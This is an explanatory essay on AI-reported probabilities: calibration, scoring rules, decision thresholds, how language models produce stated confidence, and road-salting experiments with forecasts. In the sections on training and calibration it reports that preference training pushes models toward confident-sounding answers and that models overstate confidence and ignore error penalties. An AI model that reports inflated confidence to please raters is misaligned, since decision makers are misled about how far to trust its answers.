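# How decision makers use probabilities reported by AI advisors

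## What a reported probability is and how it should enter a decision

A reported probability is a number between 0% and 100% that an advisor attaches to a claim to tell someone else how likely the claim is to be true. Weather forecasters were experimenting with such numbers in the early twentieth century, and doctors and intelligence analysts use them too. AI systems now produce many of them. A hospital's software estimates the chance that a tumor is malignant. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gives a probability for an election outcome or adds "fairly sure" to an answer. Someone then has to decide whether to operate, or whether to publish the answer or check it again.

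Statistics provides tests of whether a reported probability is any good, and decision theory provides a rule for acting on it. Both can be stated briefly, and most experiments on how people use AI probabilities take one or the other as their standard.

### The chance of an event and the chance that an answer is right

Suppose a diagnostic system reports 5% for a patient with a suspected infection, meaning the probability of an event, that the patient has the infection. Another system, working from the same evidence, answers "no infection" and reports 95%, meaning the probability that its answer is correct. Subtracting either number from 100 gives the other, but a reader who doesn't know which kind of probability is being reported can be wrong by 90 points. When there are more than two possible answers, subtraction gives only the combined probability of the others. For example, 60% confidence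 in "pneumonia" leaves 40% for all other diagnoses together, but doesn't show how to divide it among them.

Researchers use different prompts to get these numbers out of language models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the experimenters showed each model a four-option question and the model's own earlier answer, then had it rate how likely that answer was to be correct by picking one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Such a statement, in words or as a number, is usually called verbalized confidence. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses a forecasting prompt to get the probability that an event will happen. One version also has the model state how confident it is in that probability, which is a separate judgment. The 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads is not in doubt, but a 50% chance in an obscure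 by-election may be little more than a guess, which a day's reading could move to 80%. Anyone who can wait and learn more would want to know which kind of 50% they have.

The same prompt instructs a model to return a number even if it cannot answer, and in that case to use the base rate (how often events of that kind happen in general). A reader therefore cannot tell from the number alone whether it rests on close study of the case or is the figure any similar case would have received.

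### Calibration and discrimination

In a hypothetical group of 300 patients, 60 (20%) are ill. Model A assigns each patient a 20% probability of illness. Model B assigns 5% to 200 patients, of whom 10 are ill, and 50% to the other 100, of whom 50 are ill.

Both models are perfectly calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% happen. In Model A's 20% group, 20% of people are ill, and the share of ill people in each of Model B's two groups also matches the probability given. But Model A would not help a doctor with ten beds decide who should get them.

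Model A lacks discrimination, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. A common measure is the c statistic, or AUROC. It is how often a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Model B scores about 0.81.

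A model can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Among 894 women awaiting surgery, its c statistic was 0.91, which is high. But there were 23% more malignant tumors than its probabilities implied, so those probabilities were too low on average. The c statistic depends only on how the model ranks patients, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged.

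Calibration is the easier property to repair from outside. If events that a model puts at 10% happen 20% of the time, somebody can relabel the 10% as 20%. But relabeling can't separate patients who were given the same probability, and careless relabeling can erase differences between patients who were given different ones. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories) that Gupta and Ramdas had recommended in 2022 for its low calibration error. On a dataset with a hundred categories, the method cut average miscalibration by more than 90%, but it also cut the share of pictures classified correctly, which Gupta and Ramdas had not examined, from 77.5% to 48.3%.

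The same two ideas apply to confidence in answers, where discrimination means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much this helps users. Their 110 participants watched short animations of colored dots and judged which color was most common, with help from a simulated AI that gave an answer and a confidence rating. Before the advice, participants were right about 55% of the time. Four versions of the AI were all right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants' final accuracy rose from 67% with the version that had no separation to 78% with the version that had near-perfect separation. Participants also reached 78% with a fifth version, which had near-perfect separation but was right only 55% of the time. They saw the correct answer after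 every trial, so they had a hundred chances to learn how informative the confidence ratings were, which is far more feedback than most users of real systems get.

### A score that rewards honest reporting

Counting right answers is a bad way to grade probabilities because good and bad probabilities can get the same score. If Model A's 20% is treated as the answer "healthy" for everyone, it is right for 240 of the 300 patients. Model B's 5% group yields 190 right answers and its 50% group yields 50 whichever answer one picks, for the same total of 240. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which an event has a true probability of 60%, Alice reports 60% and Bob reports 100%. Both predict that it will happen, so both have an accuracy of 60%, although Bob's number is badly wrong.

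A proper scoring rule avoids this. It is a way of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster does best by reporting its true probability. The best-known example comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau who worried that forecasters were playing the scoring system when they should have been reporting what they expected. For a yes/no event, the Brier score in its modern form is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. One averages this over all the forecasts, and lower is better. (Brier's original version added up the error for "rain" and the error for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2.)

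To see why honesty pays, let q be the true probability as far as the forecaster can tell, and p the number the forecaster reports. The penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² otherwise. On average that comes to

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot control q(1 − q), and the other term reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. Alice's expected score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

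On the 300 patients, Model A scores 0.16 and Model B scores 0.115. Resin sets out a standard way to decompose such scores, in which the average score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty here is the score a constant base-rate forecast would get, which is 0.16 for these patients. Neither model has any miscalibration. Model A's discrimination is zero and Model B's is 0.045, so discrimination accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

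Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, describes common misreadings of the score. If patients' true risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, someone who knew every risk exactly would score about 0.167 rather than zero, because knowing that a patient's risk is 50% doesn't reveal whether that patient will fall ill. Comparing scores across different populations can mislead, since forecasting the base rate for every patient scores 0.25 when half the patients are ill and 0.09 when a tenth are. A low score also does not guarantee good calibration.

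Hoessly also points out that reporting a number 10 points too high adds only 0.01 to the expected score. An advisor with another motive for shading the number, such as fear of blame, might accept that penalty. The penalty also does not depend on the consequences of the error. Raising a patient's probability from 5% to 15% adds as much to the expected score as raising it from 50% to 60%, though perhaps only one of those errors changes the treatment.

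### From a probability to an action

Which errors change the treatment depends on what the mistakes cost. Let c_FP be the cost of acting needlessly (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of failing to act when action was needed (a false negative). "Cost" covers pain and worry as well as money, and each cost is the extra harm compared with having chosen correctly. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, then

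expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_FP

expected cost of not acting = p × c_FN

Acting is the cheaper choice when p is greater than

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The decision threshold is the probability above which acting has a lower expected harm than not acting. If a needless operation does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Doctors have had this rule since the 1970s, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended it to the choice between treating at once, testing first and not treating.

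ADNEX is used to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues report that a 10% probability of cancer is a commonly recommended threshold for advanced surgery. Using that threshold means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for every woman with cancer who gets one. Among the 894 women, 578 were at or above the threshold, and 164 of those had benign tumors. Of the 316 below it, 20 had cancer. But when researchers discussed the threshold with clinicians from several countries, the clinicians gave values from 5% to 40%. A woman with a 20% probability of cancer could therefore get advanced surgery from one surgeon and conservative surgery from another, and both could be acting correctly on the same number. A better model would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about how bad a needless operation is compared with a missed cancer.

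Most people can't put a figure on how bad each kind of error would be. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) suggests running the formula backwards, which requires only a rough comparison of the two errors. A probability p justifies action only if failing to act would be at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as acting needlessly. For a 20% probability the ratio is 4. The paper's example is a healthy 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would make sense only if under-treating her were at least about 16 times as bad as over-treating her. The researchers doubt that it is and recommend waiting.

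The value of discrimination also depends on the threshold. If a needless treatment is a loss of 1 and a missed patient is a loss of 9, the threshold is 10%. A doctor using Model A treats all 300 patients, since each has a 20% probability, for a loss of 240 from treating the 240 healthy ones. A doctor using Model B treats only the 100 patients at 50%. The 50 needless treatments add a loss of 50 and the 10 missed patients add 90, for a total of 140. But Model B is worth no more than Model A to a doctor with a threshold of 3%, who would treat everybody under either model, or to one with a threshold of 60%, who would treat nobody.

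Calibration gives decision makers a guarantee, which *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) divides into "no surprises" and "no regrets". "No surprises" means that the average cost a decision maker calculates from the numbers is the average cost they will bear, and "no regrets" means that no other way of turning the numbers into actions would do better on average than taking them at face value. The converse also holds. By a theorem in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a forecaster whose numbers can be safely acted on in every possible decision must be perfectly calibrated. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since Model A meets it and still has a cost of 240. It also covers only decision makers who know nothing about the case beyond the number, as the version in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes explicit.

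### Dividing the work between advisor and decision maker

The threshold rule separates the probability from the value of the outcomes, which suggests a division of labor known as the fact/value split. The advisor estimates probabilities, and the decision maker alone judges how good or bad the outcomes are. This split is attractive for AI because a single model could serve both cautious and bold surgeons.

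Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes an economic argument for training a model with a strictly proper scoring rule and leaving the costs of errors to the user. The alternative is to build those costs into training, for instance by penalizing missed cancers more heavily, so that the output already leans toward caution. The two approaches can in theory lead to identical decisions, but training has limits in practice, and Gans argues that building in the costs can weaken the incentive to learn fine distinctions between cases, which no later adjustment can restore. Under Gans's assumptions, which include a user who applies the threshold correctly, leaving the costs to the user is at least as good for every decision maker who maximizes expected utility. When working out the threshold takes more attention than people have, Gans finds that building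 in the costs can be better.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version from AI safety research. The system's probabilities would depend only on its data and starting assumptions, not on the consequences of reporting them. Separate code around the predictor would apply values by withholding an answer when the predicted harm from releasing it exceeds a set limit. Part of this design exists only as a list of requirements.

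Philosophers have long argued over whether an advisor can keep values out of its estimates. Even if it can, the split works only under three conditions.

1. The reader takes the number to mean what the advisor meant. A 95% that stands for "this answer is right" must not arrive as a 95% chance of disease. Words carry the same danger: in the ten-class prompt described earlier, "Likely" covers 60% to 70%, and a patient who hears the word may have 90% in mind.

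2. The reader combines the number with other knowledge and applies a threshold correctly. Suppose that 20 of the 200 patients in Model B's 5% group have a rash, that the model had no data on rashes, and that 8 of the group's 10 ill patients are among those 20. For a patient with the rash the right figure is 40%, and a doctor with a 10% threshold who follows the model will wrongly send that patient home. But if the model had already used the rash, raising its number would count the same evidence twice, so the doctor needs to know what went into it. Applying the threshold is a separate skill, which researchers have tested with, among other things, a game about salting icy roads.

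3. The choice of what to quantify does not itself settle a question of value. A system might give a surgeon the probability of cancer and no probability of complications from the operation. Every number it reports could be perfectly calibrated, and the surgeon would still be weighing a precise risk against a vague one. A scoring rule offers no protection here, because it grades only the probabilities that somebody chose to report.

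## Where a language model's stated confidence comes from

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 choices in a collaborative task with images and got 53% right. The probabilities it computed while answering averaged 97%, but the confidence it stated when asked about the same answers averaged 55%. Software could show a user either number as the model's "confidence". A third number comes from asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree.

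### Three ways to get a number

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the letter the model picks. For a longer answer, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of all its tokens and often adjusts for length, since every extra token makes the product smaller. The result measures how likely the model is to write those words, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true. For example, if "Paris" and "It's Paris" are both likely replies, each gets only part of the model's total probability for answering Paris.

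Reading token probabilities takes almost no extra computing, but many companies don't release them for their commercial models. The probabilities also tend to need correcting. A common correction, temperature scaling, raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Researchers choose T using questions with known answers. With T = 4, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% become about 51%, 16%, 16% and 16%. For GPT-4.1, T was 16.5, which lowered its average confidence from 97% to 53%.

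Agreement can be measured without access to the model's internals by asking the same question, say, 20 times with some randomness in the replies. If 16 replies give the same answer, the confidence is 80%. This costs 20 times as much as asking once, and with free-text answers somebody has to decide which replies mean the same thing. The method measures consistency, so a model with a settled misconception can get 100% for a wrong answer. Training doesn't easily remove this weakness. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other subjects they tracked how consistently the model answered.

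Of the methods that work with any model, asking it to state a probability takes the least compute. The model writes "85%" one token at a time, like any other text, and the number need not match the token probabilities or the rate of agreement. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that the stated probabilities mostly fell between 80% and 100% and were mostly multiples of five, according to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). Asking for several possible answers, each with its own probability, reduced the calibration error.

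Users normally see only what the model writes. They therefore depend on stated confidence and on behavior such as hedging or refusing to answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Early studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether a model's stated confidence is more reliable than its token probabilities. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Kadavath and colleagues, among others, showed in 2022 that models could express calibrated confidence if prompted appropriately. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidence stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the calibration error. But in a later review, summarized in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026),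 Steyvers and Peters judged stated confidence to be less reliable than token probabilities.

The GPT-4.1 figures suggest how both could be right. The model's raw token probabilities were far worse calibrated than its stated confidence, but temperature scaling removed most of the difference. The raw probabilities, the scaled probabilities and the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well (AUROC between 0.62 and 0.65). The result of the comparison therefore depends on whether somebody has corrected the token probabilities, and on whether the test measures calibration or discrimination.

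### How training changes the number

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Developers usually score these predictions with a proper scoring rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the resulting models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

Companies then train the model on human preferences to make it a better chatbot. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. Further training pushes the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident replies, the chatbot will learn to sound confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined such preference data and found a bias against uncertain language. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave reward models the same reply with a high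 or a low confidence score attached, and all the reward models tested were biased toward the high-confidence version. This kind of training can raise a model's stated confidence without making it right more often.

Unlike the Brier score, a reward for correctness alone gives a model no incentive to report its confidence honestly, because the reward is the same whether the model states 60% or 100%. This reward produced the most overconfidence of those that *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested on small models. Many benchmarks similarly encourage guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might be right.

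Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also report that chatbots are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Some studies elicit confidence by showing a model its own previous answer, which may raise the stated confidence.

### How well calibrated current models are

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Some outside groups publish their own measurements. Scale Labs, for example, computes a calibration error from stated confidence for its leaderboard on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, though it ranks the models by accuracy.

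ConfidenceBench tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of them were practically unknowable, such as the color of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was among the newest.

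Several other studies allow a comparison across tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) had models tell real faces from generated ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) had models read values off charts and tables. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions about images. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models look for fabrications in text. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis with its results. The table gives average stated confidence minus accuracy, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

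| Task | Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting generated portraits | Claude Fable 5 | −5.7 |
| Detecting generated portraits | GPT-5.6-sol | +0.1 |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | −7.8 |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6-sol | +0.8 |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 | +10.1 |
| Finding fabrications | GPT-6-sol | +16 |
| Resolving open conjectures | One frontier model | +51.4 |

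On the charts, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but one was right 97% of the time and the other 84%. The task affects calibration at least as much as the model does. Among the specialized judging models in the fabrication study, the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%. A good calibration score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on somebody else's questions.

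Badly calibrated probabilities can still help rank outcomes by likelihood. The model resolved only 2 of the 42 conjectures to which it gave a 50–59% chance, but 3 of the 8 to which it gave an 80–89% chance. Ranking can also fail. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models guessed an author's age from written answers. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher for wrong guesses.

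### An experiment on committing or abstaining

A model's stated confidence may be more closely related to whether it chooses to answer at all than to whether its answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this at Google DeepMind in two stages. The main models were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Without any written reasoning, they answered up to 2,000 four-option factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset, and 500 harder ten-option science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro.

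In the first stage, each model answered a question. In a separate prompt, it then saw the question and its answer and rated its confidence, either on the ten-class scale described earlier or as a number from 0 to 100. Kumaran also recorded the token probabilities and corrected them with temperature scaling fitted on other questions. The prompts at this stage did not mention abstaining. In the second stage, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to send the answer to a fictitious user or abstain.

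If stated confidence is simply an estimate of correctness, one might expect it to predict the choice about as well as it predicts correctness. Kumaran measured both with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. These are the SimpleQA results, using the ten classes for stated confidence:

| Model | Stated confidence: right or wrong | Stated confidence: commit or abstain | Token probability: right or wrong | Token probability: commit or abstain |
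|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Gemma 4's stated confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, but it predicted well what the model would do next. Across both datasets, stated confidence predicted the model's choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 when confidence was expressed in the ten classes and 0.20 when it was expressed as a number. (The second figure excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where over 98% of its numbers were 100.) Token probabilities predicted the two outcomes about equally well, with a median difference of only 0.02, though there were exceptions such as GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

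This difference is weaker evidence against a model's stated confidence than it seems, because an honest estimate can also produce it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to half its answers and 60% to the other half, and commits only to the 90% answers. Its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it commits to, for an AUROC of 1. But some of the 90% answers are wrong and many of the 60% answers are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70.

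Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that a straight-line fit on the token probabilities could predict, and tested what was left. With the ten classes, the remainder still predicted the choice for every model on both datasets (median AUROC 0.64), but it no longer predicted correctness (median 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from the token probabilities, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the choice (0.63).

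The model's internal activity also links its stated confidence to its choice to abstain. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier using that activity just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran also found a direction in the activity that was specific to stated confidence, and pushing the model along it changed how often it abstained. This is evidence that stated confidence and the choice to abstain draw on a common internal state, but not that stating the confidence causes the choice.

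Four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, gave similar results for stated confidence. It predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 0.16. The contrast with token probabilities is much less secure for these models. Kumaran had token probabilities for only seven combinations, and in four of those they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence did. After a long chain of reasoning, a model may give nearly all the probability to the answer it has reached, so its token probabilities no longer reflect uncertainty from earlier in the reasoning. Researchers have not yet agreed on a better measure.

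### Whether the number already contains a judgment about cost

Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence partly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer. That readiness would normally depend on how bad a mistake would be, so the number might already include a judgment that the fact/value split leaves to the user. If so, a user who then applied their own decision threshold would count the severity of errors twice.

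The experiment can't settle this because it set no explicit penalty for a wrong answer. The closest thing to a penalty was a warning in the standard second-stage prompt to be careful and to abstain if no option was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the SimpleQA questions with the warning and on 35% without it. It had given its confidence ratings before the warning, and they were the same in both cases, so how often a model abstains can change a lot without any change in the ratings it has already given.

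Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, did vary the cost. Models gained one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. Answering is then worthwhile only if

probability of being right ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The researchers raised the penalty as high as 100, and stated confidence barely moved. Neither did the rate of abstention. With penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67%, which usually called for abstaining, but its choices matched the rule only 26% of the time. Applying the rule to its stated numbers from outside would have cut its average loss from 0.54 to 0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

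The models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* did better when the prompt told them to abstain below a given confidence threshold, and they used their confidence to do so. The two studies tested different models, but together they suggest that models can follow a threshold more easily than they can work one out from a penalty.

The stated number therefore probably doesn't reflect the cost of errors in the case at hand. It could still carry a fixed bias toward committing to an answer, left over from training that rewarded confident answers, and raising the error penalty stated in a prompt wouldn't reveal it. Developers who deliberately weight some errors more heavily in training know the weights they used, but nobody knows the size of this bias. Recalibration would remove it if it were the same for every answer, but the part of stated confidence that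 Kumaran isolated varies between questions, and recalibration can't separate a well-founded 80% from an inflated one.

That part may also be ordinary error. A question that sounds familiar could raise both a model's stated confidence and its readiness to commit without making the answer any more likely to be right. Kumaran's method would not distinguish this from a concern about consequences, since either would predict the choice and be unrelated to correctness. The flat numbers that Wang and colleagues found make error, or a habit from training, more likely. In that case, users who apply their own threshold are probably not counting the consequences twice, but they are applying it to a number that is too high for some answers and too low for others, which changing the threshold won't fix.

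## Turning a probability into an action: evidence from weather forecasts

Even a well-calibrated probability is of little use to someone who can't act on it. Weather is a good field for testing whether people can act on probabilities, because forecasters have had decades to check theirs against what happened. Newspapers and broadcasters in the United States have reported the chance of rain since 1965. Researchers can therefore give ordinary people reliable probabilities and study the decisions they make with them.

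### The road-salting game

In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), 304 psychology students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated winter days, they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of virtual money. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to 32°F (0°C) or below, the company paid a $6,000 penalty. After each decision, the game showed the actual temperature.

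Salting is cheaper on average when the chance of a freeze is above 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%. The threshold rule given earlier leads to the same figure, since failing to salt before a freeze costs $5,000 more than salting. At a 10% chance of freezing, the expected penalty for not salting is 0.10 × $6,000 = $600, which is less than the $1,000 cost of salting, so the manager should not salt. At 25%, the expected penalty is $1,500, so the manager should salt.

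LeClerc took these forecasts from records for two cities in Washington State, not from an AI. Each night's temperature was drawn at random according to the stated probability, so the probabilities were well calibrated. On half of the days, LeClerc doubled the spread of possible temperatures, which raised the average forecast error from 3.3°F to 6.5°F, and adjusted the probabilities to match.

All the students saw the same temperature forecasts. One group also saw the chance of a freeze as a percentage, and another saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". Instead of a probability, a third group saw a recommendation from a "decision support aid" that applied the 16.7% threshold for them. The fourth group saw only the temperature forecasts. LeClerc scored each choice by its expected cost, so luck did not affect the scores. The last two columns of the table cover nights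 just below and just above the threshold.

| Format | Cost above the best possible, per night | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted needlessly (10–16% chance) | Failed to salt (17–23% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |
| Advice only | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |

Adding a percentage cut the avoidable cost by about a third, and adding a frequency cut it by about as much. Both groups given numbers did significantly better than the group given only temperatures, but only the frequency group clearly did better than the group given advice. The numbers also raised trust, though it stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

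These results come from the 150 students who started with the more accurate forecasts. Among the 134 who started with the less accurate ones, the format made no significant difference to cost or trust, so the benefit of giving a number may depend on a good first experience with the forecaster. LeClerc had dropped another 20 students for careless play.

### How players used the number

A manager who ignored every forecast and salted every night would have paid $1,000 a night. The best possible strategy cost $924 a night when forecasts were accurate and $1,000 otherwise, so always salting would have cost an average of only $38 a night more. Every group in the table did far worse than a manager who always salted. The probabilities helped people who would otherwise have gambled too much, but did not stop them from gambling.

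LeClerc attributes this partly to a well-known tendency to take risks when choosing between a sure loss and a possible larger one. The prize money may also have contributed. Students earned $1 in cash for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the amount they would have left if they salted every night. That strategy therefore earned them no cash, and a student who had already fallen below $24,000 had no more cash to lose. Not salting could make sense for the student even when it was a bad choice for the company.

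Judging by their own accounts, few students even weighed the cost of the salt against the penalty. Only two of the 155 who had seen a percentage or a frequency mentioned doing so. About a fifth named a cutoff for the chance of a freeze. The average cutoff was 31% among those who had seen percentages and 27 days out of 100 among those who had seen frequencies, both well above the 16.7% that the costs implied.

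These results matter for the fact/value split because it relies on the decision maker to supply the threshold. The students in the game had no personal value judgments to make, since LeClerc had fixed the value of every outcome in dollars. They sensibly salted more often as the chance of a freeze rose, but almost none of them reported calculating the threshold, which only required dividing one number by another.

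### Advice, false alarms and compliance

The advice-only group had an aid that applied the threshold and told them what to do, but their costs were not significantly lower than those of the group given only temperatures. On average, students followed the aid for three days and then abandoned it. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the aid's arithmetic to some students and the long-run benefit of following it to others. Neither explanation reduced costs or raised trust, although students with advice made somewhat fewer mistakes near the threshold.

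Good advice can look bad in this game. On the 60 days with accurate forecasts, the aid recommended salting 42 times, and on 25 of those nights the roads would not have frozen. Somebody who correctly salts at a 20% chance of freezing will waste the salt four times out of five. Without the probability, a player can't easily tell whether such a false alarm came from good advice or bad advice.

LeClerc tested this with another 388 students, in a 60-day version with a $5,000 penalty, which made the threshold 20%. The aid recommended salting when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the students with an aid also saw the percentage. LeClerc measured compliance by comparing how often these students made the recommended choice with how often students without an aid made the same choice. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

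| Aid recommends salting from | False alarms | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When the aid was set correctly at 20%, adding the percentage raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and lowered the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. Admitting uncertainty here made people more likely to follow a warning, although forecasters often worry that it will give people an excuse to ignore one. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83 on a six-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

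Another way to reduce false alarms is to warn less often. Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to compliance, trust or cost, but this was a weak test because it only reduced false alarms from 64% to 60%. No forecast in the set gave more than a 51% chance of freezing, so even the strictest aid was wrong about half the time.

It is less clear whether adding advice to a probability improves decisions. LeClerc's dissertation recommends giving both, but LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reported that students given both did no better than students given only the probability. This comparison is across experiments, because the experiment that combined the two had no group given only the probability. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the probability.

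### Low probabilities that still call for action

Students who saw percentages made their worst decisions just above the threshold at which treating the roads was worthwhile. At a 17–23% chance of freezing, they left the roads untreated 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only a temperature. Percentages improved decisions overall but made them worse in this range.

In a further experiment, with 294 students, the temperature might plunge to 0°F (−18°C) or below on one night of the game. Ordinary salt would not work in such cold. A special salt would, but it cost $2,000, and going without it risked a $12,000 penalty. Each student was assigned one of four probabilities of the plunge. Some saw the probability as a percentage, some saw only the forecast temperature, and some saw how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night. The table gives the share who bought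 the special salt.

| Chance of 0°F or below | Percentage | Temperature only | Odds compared with a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 28% | 41% |
| 17% | 17% | 38% | 65% |
| 24% | 18% | 74% | 91% |
| 31% | 29% | 83% | 91% |

The percentage group also saw the temperature, so adding the percentage made students less careful. A forecast of 2°F sounds alarmingly close to zero, while a 31% chance may sound like "probably not". Each figure in the table comes from only about 24 students, but the gaps at 24% and 31% are very large.

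LeClerc counts the special salt as the right choice from 17% upward. The case for it was actually stronger. With a forecast low between 2°F and 6°F, an ordinary freeze was practically certain, so the real choice was between the two kinds of salt. If p is the chance of the plunge, the expected costs are

ordinary salt: $1,000 + p × $12,000

special salt: $2,000

The special salt is therefore cheaper whenever p is above about 8%. It was the right choice at all four probabilities, and the percentage group chose it least often at each one.

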